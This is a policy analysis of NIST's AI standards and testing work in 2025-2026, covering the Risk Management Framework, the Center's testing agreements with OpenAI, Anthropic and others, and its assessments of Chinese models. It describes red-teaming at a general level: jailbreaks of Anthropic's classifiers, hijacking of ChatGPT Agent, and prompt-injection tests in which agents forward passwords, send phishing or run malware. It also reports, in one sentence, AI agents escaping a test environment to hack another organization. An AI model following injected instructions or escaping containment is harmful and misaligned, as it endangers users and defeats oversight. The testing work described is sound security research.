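### The Risk Management Framework

In July 2025, the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* recommended that NIST remove climate change, misinformation, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. The plan made this recommendation in a passage on free speech, where it also called for federal purchasing rules that would let the government buy large language models only from developers who ensure that their systems are objective and "free from top-down ideological bias".

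The instruction is narrow if read literally. Diversity, equity and inclusion usually refers to an organization's policies on staff and participation, such as who sits on the team that reviews a model. Whether the model makes more mistakes about one group of people than another is a separate, technical question, so NIST could delete all three references and keep the framework's advice on harmful bias. But an official could also read the instruction broadly and remove that advice, reasoning that concern about bias between groups is part of diversity policy.

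NIST does not appear to have published a revised framework by late 2026. In October 2025, three months after the plan, its general AI page still defined trustworthy AI in the framework's terms, including "fair with harmful bias managed". But NIST seems to have made the framework less prominent in the consortium's documents. In 2023 it wanted members to contribute models and data that would put the framework into practice, while the application page of October 2026 does not mention the framework.

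A revision would not bind anyone, because the framework is voluntary. A hospital that built its purchasing rules on the 2023 edition could keep using them. But hospital staff who want a triage system tested for bias can now point to federal guidance, and a vendor would find it easier to refuse if a new edition dropped that guidance.

### What the Institute had actually done

Most of the federal work at issue did not belong to the Institute. NIST published the framework in January 2023 and started a public working group on generative AI that June, according to a timeline it gave its advisory committee in June 2024. Vice President Harris did not announce the Institute until November 2023. NIST's studies of bias in facial recognition are older still. ARIA, the programme for assessing risks and impacts, came from NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, according to the agency's *ARIA Data Transfer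 Agreement Reference*. The Laboratory is a separate part of NIST and kept its name in June 2025.

Of these areas, the Institute was most involved in synthetic content, where it had an actual programme that could be cut. Its first director promoted watermarking, the Department of Commerce made watermarking a priority for the consortium, and the 2023 notice tasked the consortium with developing "guidance and tools for authenticating digital content". NIST also published a draft on synthetic content for public comment in April 2024.

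Fairness was much less prominent. It appears once in the 2023 notice, as a kind of expertise that members might offer, and none of the consortium's nine tasks mentions fairness or bias. One task, on how people "make sense of and engage with AI", could have included it. There is little public evidence that the Institute itself ever tested a model for unfair treatment. Misinformation does not appear in the notice. BENGAL, the group that now covers it, began after the administration told NIST to delete the word "misinformation" from the framework.

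The Center did not take up these subjects either. In March 2026 slides, NIST (2026) divided its AI work between the Center and the Laboratory, and listed the Center's focus areas as the spread of American AI at home, its adoption abroad, competition with China, secure deployment and protection from adversaries. Lutnick's national-security criterion would have excluded most fairness work anyway. Britain's institute, under a Labour government, had also dropped bias, as Fortune reported. A team that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities may want to specialize, so leaving fairness out of the Center's tasks is weak evidence of hostility to the subject. The edits to the consortium's terms are stronger evidence, because the consortium was a large, unpaid network that could work on several subjects at once.

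### Were NIST's standards a form of censorship?

Lutnick's claim that officials had used security standards for censorship is most plausible here. Treating misinformation as a risk requires someone to decide what is false, and a company that wants good relations with the government may accept the government's view. Even a voluntary guide can have this effect. If a federal agency asked its suppliers how they followed the framework, for example, a chatbot developer might make its product refuse questions about a disputed medical treatment, because a refusal is easier to defend than a wrong answer.

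The administration's allies also complained about the models themselves. The *America First AI Agenda*, from the pro-Trump think tank America First Policy Institute, argued that Silicon Valley's systems spread "anti-conservative bias", citing research from 2023 and 2025. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, simply wanted NIST to go "back to basics" by setting standards and measuring AI models, FedScoop reported the day after the Action Plan appeared. Industry could then use the standards for whatever evaluations it liked.

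NIST's documents provide little support for the censorship charge. In its 2023 notice, NIST did not ask members to suppress or remove anything. It also could not have used ARIA to police chatbots, because its agreement with developers rules out using the results for oversight or certification. The charge has some merit when applied to the framework's references to misinformation, although Lutnick gave no example of a company that had censored anything because of NIST.

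The free-speech objection has less force against authentication and almost none against fairness work. A watermark can show that a video came from an AI system, but viewers must still judge whether the video's message is true. A better free-speech objection to authentication is that a record of where a file came from could expose an anonymous author. Checking whether a bank's model treats equally creditworthy applicants alike doesn't restrict anyone's speech.

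The Action Plan also gives the government more influence over what models say than the framework did. Developers can ignore voluntary guidance, but those that want federal contracts would have to convince officials that their models are free from ideological bias, which the plan leaves the officials to judge. The administration could answer that any customer may specify what it buys and that private users can choose another model. That answer is reasonable for a product made only for the government, but weaker for a general model, because a developer that retrains it to win a contract may well sell the same version to everyone else.

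Meeting the request to reduce ideological bias also requires the expertise that NIST removed from its list. To measure political bias, testers might ask a model to draft a speech for a Republican and then for a Democrat with the same record, and compare how often it refuses or adds criticism. Fairness researchers use the same method when they change only the name on a job application and compare the results.

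### What people harmed by biased systems lost

Critics worry that people whom AI systems treat unfairly will lose a federal body that was working on the problem. Tech Policy Press published a related criticism, that the Center's emphasis on innovation and national security would affect research agendas as well as governance. But the writer also thought it naive to pretend that the Institute had never been a means for the United States to assert its dominance.

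The concern about fairness work is overstated as it applies to the Institute, which had little public record on fairness. The Institute also had no power over employers, so a woman rejected by a hiring system because of her sex could not have complained to it. Laws against discrimination do not depend on NIST, and other agencies and the courts enforce them.

The concern is stronger as a claim about measurement. To win her case, the woman may need to show that the system treats women worse than equally qualified men, and the employer may dispute whatever test her expert uses. A method that NIST had developed with companies and universities would be harder to dismiss. Similarly, a police force choosing between facial recognition systems can compare their error rates for different groups only if someone has tested them all in the same way. NIST has done this kind of work for decades, and the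 old consortium could have extended it to chatbots and hiring tools. It had not visibly done so by March 2025, so the public mostly lost the possibility of future tests rather than existing ones.

The remaining fairness and content-harm work is mainly in the Information Technology Laboratory, including ARIA and the consortium group that supports it. This work has no more legal protection than the Institute had. The framework is most at risk because the White House has already asked for changes to it. If NIST read that request broadly and also removed the material on harmful bias, the loss would probably be greater than anything it cut from the consortium's terms. The framework is written for any organization that builds or uses AI, while the terms apply to a few hundred members.

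## Testing agreements with AI developers

Testing of frontier models continued in 2025, while work on fairness declined. When Lutnick told the Center to make voluntary agreements with developers, it already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which the Institute had signed in August 2024.

### The memoranda of August 2024

On 29 August 2024, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced that Anthropic and OpenAI had each signed a memorandum of understanding with the Institute, a document recording what the two parties intend to do together. The Institute was to receive access to "major new models" from both companies before and after their public release. It would also work with the companies on research into how to measure models' capabilities and risks and how to reduce those risks. The Institute planned to suggest safety improvements to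 the companies, working closely with its British counterpart.

A testing agreement is still useful after a model is released, because the tester can ask for a version without safeguards, or for an account that the developer will not shut down when the tester tries to get around the safeguards.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the memoranda as not legally binding. That makes them weaker than a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), which can bind a company once signed. If OpenAI had launched a model without showing it to the Institute first, the Institute could have complained or ended the agreement, but it probably could not have sued. The texts do not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell which models counted as "major" or how long before a release the companies were supposed to provide them.

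The memoranda led to tests. NIST's news list for the Center includes two joint pre-deployment evaluations with UK AISI from before the renaming.

### The joint work of 2025

On 12 September 2025, three months after the renaming, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of its work with the Center and UK AISI.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the Center's testing, mostly of ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. For more than a year the Center had tested what OpenAI's models could do in cybersecurity, chemistry, biology and other areas that matter for national security. In July 2025 it also looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent itself. Its staff got early access to learn how the product worked, and later attacked the released version. They found two weaknesses that, in certain circumstances, could have let a skilled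 attacker take over the agent's computer session and impersonate the user on other websites. They first thought the weaknesses could not be exploited, but after further analysis they built an attack that worked about half the time. They reported this immediately, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses within one business day.

So the testers used their early access to prepare, and they seem to have found the flaws when customers were already using the product. OpenAI concluded that ongoing collaborations can "yield more value than one-off pre-deployment evaluations".

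Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) deals mainly with Constitutional Classifiers, the company's system for detecting and blocking jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to give help it is supposed to refuse. Anthropic gave both institutions several early versions of the classifiers, along with models that had full, partial or no safeguards. It also shared descriptions of how the safeguards worked, a record of known weaknesses and the classifiers' scores for each attempted jailbreak. Anthropic and the two institutions were in touch daily during critical phases.

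The testers found several ways to get harmful requests past the classifiers, some of which worked for many kinds of request. Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses and improved its detection of disguised requests. After one finding, it restructured its safeguards, because blocking only that method would have left similar ones open.

This testing continued through the renaming in June 2025. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May and Opus 4.1 in August, and government testers examined the classifiers for both models before release. There is no public evidence that either company had to sign anything new for the work to continue.

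The Center's share of this work is harder to determine. Anthropic credits most of the findings to "government red-teamers", who could be American or British. OpenAI is more specific, crediting the Center with the findings on ChatGPT Agent and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) with testing its safeguards against biological misuse, which produced more than a dozen detailed reports. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* attributes part of the institute's success to the access both companies gave it, including access to tools that are not public.

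The American government's account is much shorter. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) refers readers to the companies' posts for details and presents the work mainly as a service to American business. NIST wrote that under the AI Action Plan the Center was to "protect the private sector from AI security risks". A year earlier, NIST had presented the same agreements as a contribution to AI safety.

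Almost everything public about the Center's testing comes from the companies under test, which had an interest in appearing cooperative and chose which findings to describe. If the Center recommended a change and a company rejected it, nobody outside would know. But both companies voluntarily disclosed that outsiders had broken through their defences, and they described the problems in enough detail to make their general account credible.

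### New terms and three more companies

On 5 May 2026, the Center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Early access to models had become more valuable than it was in 2024. In April, Anthropic had said that its new model Mythos was too dangerous to release publicly because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software.

NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, also said that the Center's earlier partnerships "have been renegotiated to reflect CAISI's directives from the secretary of commerce" and the AI Action Plan, but gave no date for the renegotiation. NIST probably meant the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic, which a spokesperson told Axios were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). Nextgov/FCW's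 *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) instead took the statement to mean that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had renegotiated earlier deals.

The updated memoranda do not appear to be public either, so the announcement is the main evidence of the new terms. The Center could still evaluate models before and after their public release and do research with the developers. NIST wrote that developers "frequently" provided models with reduced or removed safeguards, which implies that they did not always do so.

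The stated purpose had changed more. In 2024 NIST wrote about safety risks and safety improvements, but in 2026 it wrote about national security, "voluntary product improvements" and giving the government a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition", a phrase from Lutnick's charter. NIST did not mention UK AISI.

The agreements also supported testing in classified environments, whereas under its charter the Center was to lead unclassified evaluations. Evaluators from other agencies could take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that the Center convenes. With classified testing, the Center's testers could, for example, check a model's answers about a weapons programme against secret records. But they could not then explain the result to company engineers without a security clearance, who might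 be the people who had to fix the problem.

NIST also said the Center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. That total seems to include assessments after release and other research, so it is not a count of models tested before release. NIST has published reports on only a few of these evaluations.

The announcement omits the terms that would matter most in a dispute: how long before a release the testers get a model, whether the Center may publish its findings without the company's consent, and what happens if the company ignores those findings. Such terms can be made public, as Anthropic showed in October 2026 when it described the access it was giving METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees received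 access roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published. Whether the Center's terms are better or worse than METR's is unknown.

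### The removed announcement

The Center took the announcement down on Friday, 8 May, three days after posting it, according to Lawfare. Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters the following Monday, in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, that the link led to an error message and later to the Center's general website. Neither the Commerce Department nor the White House immediately answered her questions.

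Every explanation since then has come from unnamed sources. The Washington Post's sources spoke of "sensitivity" at the White House, as Lawfare noted at the time. In June the Wall Street Journal reported that White House officials had instructed the Center to remove the announcement while they completed an executive order (also available from the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*). Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) reported much the same, citing a person familiar with the matter. In August, Gold's CNN report *‘It feels like early COVID’* added that the White House had told the Center the announcement would conflict with the planned order. The four reports agree, but they may share sources, and no named official has confirmed them.

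The explanation is plausible, because the June 2026 order set up a separate voluntary testing scheme under other agencies. It also fits a dispute under way when the page disappeared. *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* (Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku) described a fight between Commerce officials and national security aides over a plan to give intelligence agencies a bigger role in evaluating models. News that the Center had just signed up three more companies would have strengthened Commerce's side.

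Deleting the web page did not in itself cancel the agreements. None of these outlets reported that a company had withdrawn, and in July two sources told Transformer that the Center was still testing frontier models. But the deletion removed the fullest official description of the terms from the government's website. If the sources are right, the Center also could not decide for itself whether to publicly name the companies it worked with.

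### What a voluntary agreement can secure

The agreements give the Center early information and sometimes lead to a fix. When a flaw is clear and easy to fix, the company will probably fix it, as OpenAI did.

The Center can only advise a company to postpone a launch, which becomes a problem when fixing a model would mean a long delay. For example, testers might find, a week before launch, that a model gives real help with attacks on water utilities, when the only fix is two months of retraining and a competitor plans to launch its own model in two weeks.

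The developer also controls much of what the testers see. It might give them a version from a month before the release and then train the model further, so that the Center's results apply to a model no customer uses. It might also decide an update is too small to submit. Some of the danger arises before any release. In July 2026, as Gold recounts, OpenAI disclosed that a system of AI agents had escaped from its test environment and hacked into another organization. OpenAI had been working with the government's testers for almost two years by then.

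No developer is publicly known to have refused the Center access, although a refusal could easily stay private. In Britain, Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit a model to UK AISI for the second time in a month, according to ITPro (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House wanted American officials to review new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before the British did, "because they're American companies". This may explain why Anthropic declined. The Center is unlikely to lose access for the same reason. However, both companies had praised their work with UK AISI a year earlier, and this did not secure its access to their next models.

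The federal government can stop a model by other means. In 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to temporarily withdraw Mythos and its public version, Fable. The Center seems to have tested the model only days before, but according to Transformer its evaluations had little influence on the decision. Although the Center is part of the department, no rule required officials to consult its results before blocking a model. Lutnick had directed the Center to work with the bureau that administers export controls, but his charter gave its findings no formal weight there.

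### Would compulsion cost cooperation?

The main argument for keeping access voluntary is that a company that expects a test to end in a ban has a reason to show the testers as little as possible. The best evidence for this is what Anthropic shared in 2025. A law could require a developer to provide a model weeks before its release, but it would be much harder to make engineers talk to testers every day and explain where they thought their own safeguards were weak. Under a licensing system, the company's lawyers would probably want to check every answer first.

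Many in the industry and some in Congress value the Center's voluntary work with developers. Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, told Nextgov/FCW that the Center was the right place for the government to evaluate models and bring companies together "on a voluntary basis". Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote in his *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026) that NIST's experts had become a "trusted resource" for the leading developers by working with them. Others defend voluntary arrangements because they are flexible, whereas fixed rules could soon be out of date. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, similarly welcomed a separate set of voluntary commitments between the White House and AI companies as "in many ways a positive step", though he thought it left other questions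 unanswered.

Ben Buchanan, who helped write the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to Biden in 2023, disagrees. He told Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, that officials had recognized even then that pledges would not be enough, which was why Biden followed them with an executive order. Sanger points out that drug companies may not approve their own drugs and that Boeing may not certify its own planes. The comparison is imperfect, because regulators have agreed methods of testing drugs and aircraft but there is no agreed test for whether a frontier model is safe. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* compares AI with cars, which government engineers crash into walls before publishing the results and setting standards. A government can buy a car to crash, but it can test an unreleased model only if the developer provides it, so the comparison,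 if anything, strengthens the case for compulsory access to AI models.

Compulsion and cooperation can also coexist. OpenAI and Anthropic signed their memoranda while Biden's reporting rule for developers was still in force, though the precedent is limited because that rule covered reports and not access to models. Congress could require a minimum, such as access for the Center before every major release, and leave closer work to voluntary agreements. The draft Great American AI Act took a similar approach to private audits. As Transformer explains, it would have required frontier developers to have a licensed auditor but not to follow the auditor's recommendations.

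A legal minimum would matter most for companies that do not want to be tested. The five that signed had good reasons to cooperate, including their reputations and their hopes of selling to the government. A developer that had neglected its safeguards would have the most to hide, and it could decline. The leading companies do not seem to oppose rules in principle. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that the heads of both companies repeated their calls for tighter guardrails on 30 November 2026. They may want rules that their companies already meet and that would burden smaller competitors more.

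This evidence suggests that developers would probably keep cooperating with the Center if they had to give it access to their models, but might cooperate much less if it could ban models based on its tests. Officials argued over the same choice in May 2026. A source told the Washington Post that some people in the intelligence community thought testing "needs to be mandatory", according to MEXC's summary of the report, *White House 'knife fight' as Trump commerce officials battle national security aides* (2026). Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, alarmed the industry by suggesting that new models be tested much as the Food and Drug Administration tests drugs. Within hours, Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, wrote that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". The order Trump signed in June kept testing voluntary. The White House finalized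 the testing framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

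## Assessments of Chinese AI models

The Center can test most leading Chinese models without an agreement, because they are open-weight and its staff can download them. Between September 2025 and July 2026, the Center published five assessments of Chinese models. These assessments are the main public evidence of how it carried out the charter's tasks concerning adversaries' systems.

The White House had also asked for this work before the Center began testing. According to NIST, the AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on the Center to study Chinese frontier models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship", and to publish the results where appropriate.

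### DeepSeek, September 2025

The first assessment covered DeepSeek, the company whose R1 model had set off a rapid rise in the use of Chinese AI early in 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* announced the results on 30 September 2025. The Center compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss from OpenAI, and Opus 4 from Anthropic. Of the American models, only gpt-oss is open-weight. Customers can use the other three only through an online service.

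The comparison used 19 benchmarks, some public and others built by the Center with universities and other federal agencies. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) noted that the Center ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights rather than through the company's own service. The results therefore don't reflect any filters DeepSeek adds for its customers.

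The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in cybersecurity and software engineering. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, DeepSeek V3.1 solved 40% of the tasks and GPT-5 solved 74%. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real bugs reported in public software projects, V3.1 scored 55% and the best American model scored 67%. The models scored almost the same on tests of general knowledge.

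DeepSeek was well behind the best closed American models but mostly ahead of gpt-oss, the only American model in the test that people could download. A table that CAISI published in December 2025 gives scores for eight of the benchmarks. V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of them and lost only on the two that measured cybersecurity.

NIST also reported that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, although their listed prices were low. Developers pay by the token, a fragment of text that the model reads or writes, and some models use many more tokens than others to finish the same task. If one model charges $1 per million tokens and uses three million, the task costs $3. If another charges $2 per million and uses one million, it costs $2. Across 13 benchmarks, GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for a similar level of performance. This result supports only the claim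 that one small American model was a better buy than DeepSeek's best. NIST did not claim in its announcement that GPT-5 or Opus 4 was also cheaper.

The security tests covered two kinds of attack. In one, agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, and the agent follows them instead of its user's request. For example, an assistant asked to summarize a user's email might read a message telling it to forward a password, and do so. The Center staged such attacks in a simulated environment. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American frontier models to follow the malicious instructions. When hijacked, they sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and handed over login details. In one test, according to Ticong, R1 tried to pass on two-factor login codes in 37%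 of runs and the American models in 4%. Even a 4% rate leaves the American models vulnerable to an attacker who can send a thousand emails.

According to its slides, NIST published its first technical post on hijacking in January 2025, when the Center was still the AI Safety Institute. The post describes how the staff repaired and extended AgentDojo, a public framework for hijacking tests, adding scenarios in which the attacker runs code on the user's machine, copies a database or sends out phishing messages automatically. After the renaming, the staff put the method to a new use, comparing models by country.

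The other attack was jailbreaking, in which the user is the attacker. With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. This difference matters more for a business that puts DeepSeek behind a public chatbot without adding filters than for a determined criminal, who can download the model and remove its safeguards. As UK AISI points out, anyone can do this with an open-weight model once it is released, and that would include gpt-oss.

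The Center put "politically sensitive questions" (quoted in Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek*, 2025) to the models in English and Chinese. It then checked how far the answers agreed with claims that it attributed to the Chinese Communist Party and considered inaccurate or misleading. A question about Xinjiang, for instance, might come with a list of official claims about the region, and the model's score would depend on how many of them its answer endorsed. NIST reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many of these narratives as the American models did. The rates were still low. Ticong reports that V3.1 echoed the narratives in 5% of its answers in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models.

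NIST's announcement handled adoption worse than its other findings. It listed adoption among the areas where DeepSeek lagged, but also reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January. Ticong adds that DeepSeek V3.1 received 97.5 million queries in four weeks on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. That was about 25% more than the American open-weight model received in its first month.

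Lutnick said the report made clear that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The researchers were more careful, calling their findings preliminary and limited to the domains they had tested, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

### The later assessments

The Center assessed Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, in November 2025, and assessed DeepSeek again in April 2026, when V4 Pro appeared. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The Center completed its assessment of the model on 8 July and released it on 17 July (CAISI, 2026). Six days later, it published a preliminary assessment of the cyber capabilities of Moonshot's Kimi K3, written jointly with UK AISI (CAISI, 2026). In late November 2026, when the Center's public reports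 were halted, the GLM-5.2 assessment was still the news item on the Center's NIST web page.

| Chinese model | Published | American reference models | Lag behind US models | Security findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | 30 September 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Behind on almost every benchmark | R1-0528 12 times as likely to follow hijackers; complied with 94% of jailbroken requests, against 8% |
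| Kimi K2 Thinking | 12 December 2025 | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | Behind GPT-5 and Opus 4 on agent tasks | None reported |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 May 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | About 8 months | None reported |
| GLM-5.2 | 17 July 2026 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5; older Opus models in some tests | About 6 months overall, about 4 on cyber | Mixed: resisted public hijacking attacks, but helped to develop exploits |
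| Kimi K3 | 23 July 2026 | Leading closed models | 32% against 76% on a test of exploit development | Safeguards did not block offensive cyber work |

The lag for GLM-5.2 is the number of months between its release and that of earlier models with similar capabilities. The Center judged GLM-5.2 about as capable as GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and about as good at cyber tasks as Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

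Later reports were not as uniformly negative about Chinese models. CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1, but Kimi scored higher than any other model, including GPT-5, on one of the two mathematics tests. A month after release, it had only a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek R1 had at the same point.

The report on V4 Pro reversed the 2025 finding on cost. CAISI said it ruled out American models that performed significantly worse than V4 Pro or charged significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini for the comparison. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks that allowed a comparison, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's. The comparison counted only tasks that both models solved, so it left out money spent on tasks that either model failed.

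Of the later reports, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers security in the most detail. The Center tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on each model, using whichever worked best against it, and none succeeded against GLM-5.2. It then used an automated system to keep generating new attacks. GLM-5.2 resisted these longer than the other open-weight models tested, but not as long as the closed American models.

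GLM-5.2's safeguards against misuse were weaker. It refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests but none of the ten tasks in which the Center asked it to develop a working exploit, code that takes advantage of a flaw. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models. The biology test measured whether a model answered and how fully, but did not check whether the answers were correct.

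The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports how Kimi K3 performed in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and between steps 28 and 29 for the leading American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders, so the test is weak evidence of how K3 would perform against well-guarded companies, but the two institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended ones on its own if someone gave it initial access.

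None of these findings is evidence of sabotage. The Center's job under its charter includes looking for backdoors in adversaries' systems, but neither NIST's summary of the DeepSeek findings nor the GLM-5.2 report mentions one. A model that is easily hijacked puts its users at risk, but attackers anywhere could exploit that weakness.

### How the Center counts the months

The estimates in months are based on item response theory, a method from educational testing that uses students' right and wrong answers to estimate how able each student is and how hard each question is. The Center treats models as students and benchmark tasks as questions. A model with capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If θ and δ are equal, the probability is one half.

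For the V4 Pro report, the Center fitted this formula to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to five subject areas. On the resulting scale, each additional 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and V4 Pro scored 800. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time and Opus 4.6 about 75% of the time. V4 Pro scored close to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

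By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. DeepSeek and the Center chose different tests. On the Center's six tests of mathematics, science and routine software repair, V4 Pro was within five points of Opus 4.6 or ahead of it. It fell well behind on the other three, which were a set of hard hacking challenges, a set of abstract puzzles, and PortBench, where a model rewrites a program in another programming language. The Center built PortBench, which it had not published. The Center estimated V4 Pro's hacking score from a subset of the tasks.

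V4 Pro may have done better on public tests than on private ones because it had learned from the public questions or very similar material. That possibility is a good reason to trust private tests more. But the public mathematics tests were also too easy to show a gap, since every model in the table scored 90% or more. The Center says it fixed its list of tests before seeing any results, which counters the suspicion that it picked the ones V4 Pro would fail. That still leaves open how much weight hacking and puzzles should have in a single "capability" score.

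Other estimates of the gap are close to the Center's. The Decoder reports that UK AISI had put open models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. The Center's figures for GLM-5.2, six months overall and four on cyber, fall inside that range, and its eight months for V4 Pro falls just outside. UK AISI is not a fully independent check, because it works with the Center and wrote the testing software that the Center uses, but it has no obvious reason to favor American companies. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, put K3 at least four months behind, with six as the median guess. This is one commentator's judgement of a later model, but it is similar to the Center's figures. Thezvi also cautions that AI now improves faster, so a month's lag is a larger gap in capability than it used to be.

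### Could anyone repeat the tests?

Outsiders can repeat part of this work because the weights of GLM-5.2 and most of the capability benchmarks are public. The Center described its hardware, settings and computing budgets, and it first checked that it could reproduce the developers' own scores on public tests. It also used a prompt that Z.ai recommended for mathematics, which an evaluator trying to make a Chinese company look bad could have omitted. Without the prompt, GLM-5.2 would have scored 5 to 10% lower.

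PortBench, the hijacking test and the misuse questions are private, so readers must take the scores on these tests on trust. Keeping them private is reasonable, because published questions end up in training data and a list of dangerous biology queries should not be public. Small differences in set-up also affect scores. GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench, the test of exploit development, in the Center's own report and 24% in the joint report published six days later.

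The American half of the comparison is harder to repeat. For the capability scores in the GLM-5.2 report, the Center used versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their system-level safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. For the security and misuse tests, it used American models with the safeguards the public gets, and added none to the Chinese models. Each choice suits its purpose, and the Center disclosed both, but both favour the American side. No ordinary customer can buy a model with the capability scores of the first set-up and the safety scores of the second.

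The 2025 reports included the open-weight model gpt-oss, but the score tables for V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 include no American open-weight model. A hospital that must keep patient records on its own servers cannot use GPT-5.5, and the tables don't show how GLM-5.2 compares with American models the hospital could run itself. The Center addresses that comparison only briefly, writing that GLM-5.2 was "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" when Z.ai released it, which implies that it was probably more capable than any American one.

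### The political test on American models

The Center also gave its political test to American models, in September 2025 and again in December. The December version was expanded and was given in English, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic to GPT-5, Kimi K2 Thinking, two DeepSeek models and one Alibaba model. Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. These scores are not comparable with the September ones because the Center had added questions.

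The language effect also appears in American models. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reported research in which GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English, likely because models learn Chinese from text shaped by state media and censors. A Chinese model's high score in Chinese may therefore be due to the language as well as the developer. The right way to separate these effects is to test American models on the same questions in the same language. The difference the Center found for V3.1 was too big for language alone to explain.

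Independent work supports the Center's basic finding. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, a survey by the Asia-focused think tank CEIAS, describes one study that found censorship in R1 when researchers ran it locally and another that found party slogans in its answers about culture and tourism. The survey suggests a weakness in the Center's measure, which counts agreement with talking points. Chinese models also leave out key facts or dispute the premise of a question, and the measure could miss this. A model that refused to discuss the Tiananmen massacre might look less censored than one that repeated talking points about it.

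The test also counts only the Chinese Communist Party's claims, so repeating the American government's line on a trade dispute would not affect a model's score. The charter covers foreign influence, which explains the design, but a low score does not prove that a model is politically neutral. The reports on V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 contain no political test, and the Center gave no reason for leaving it out.

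### A standards body and its country's products

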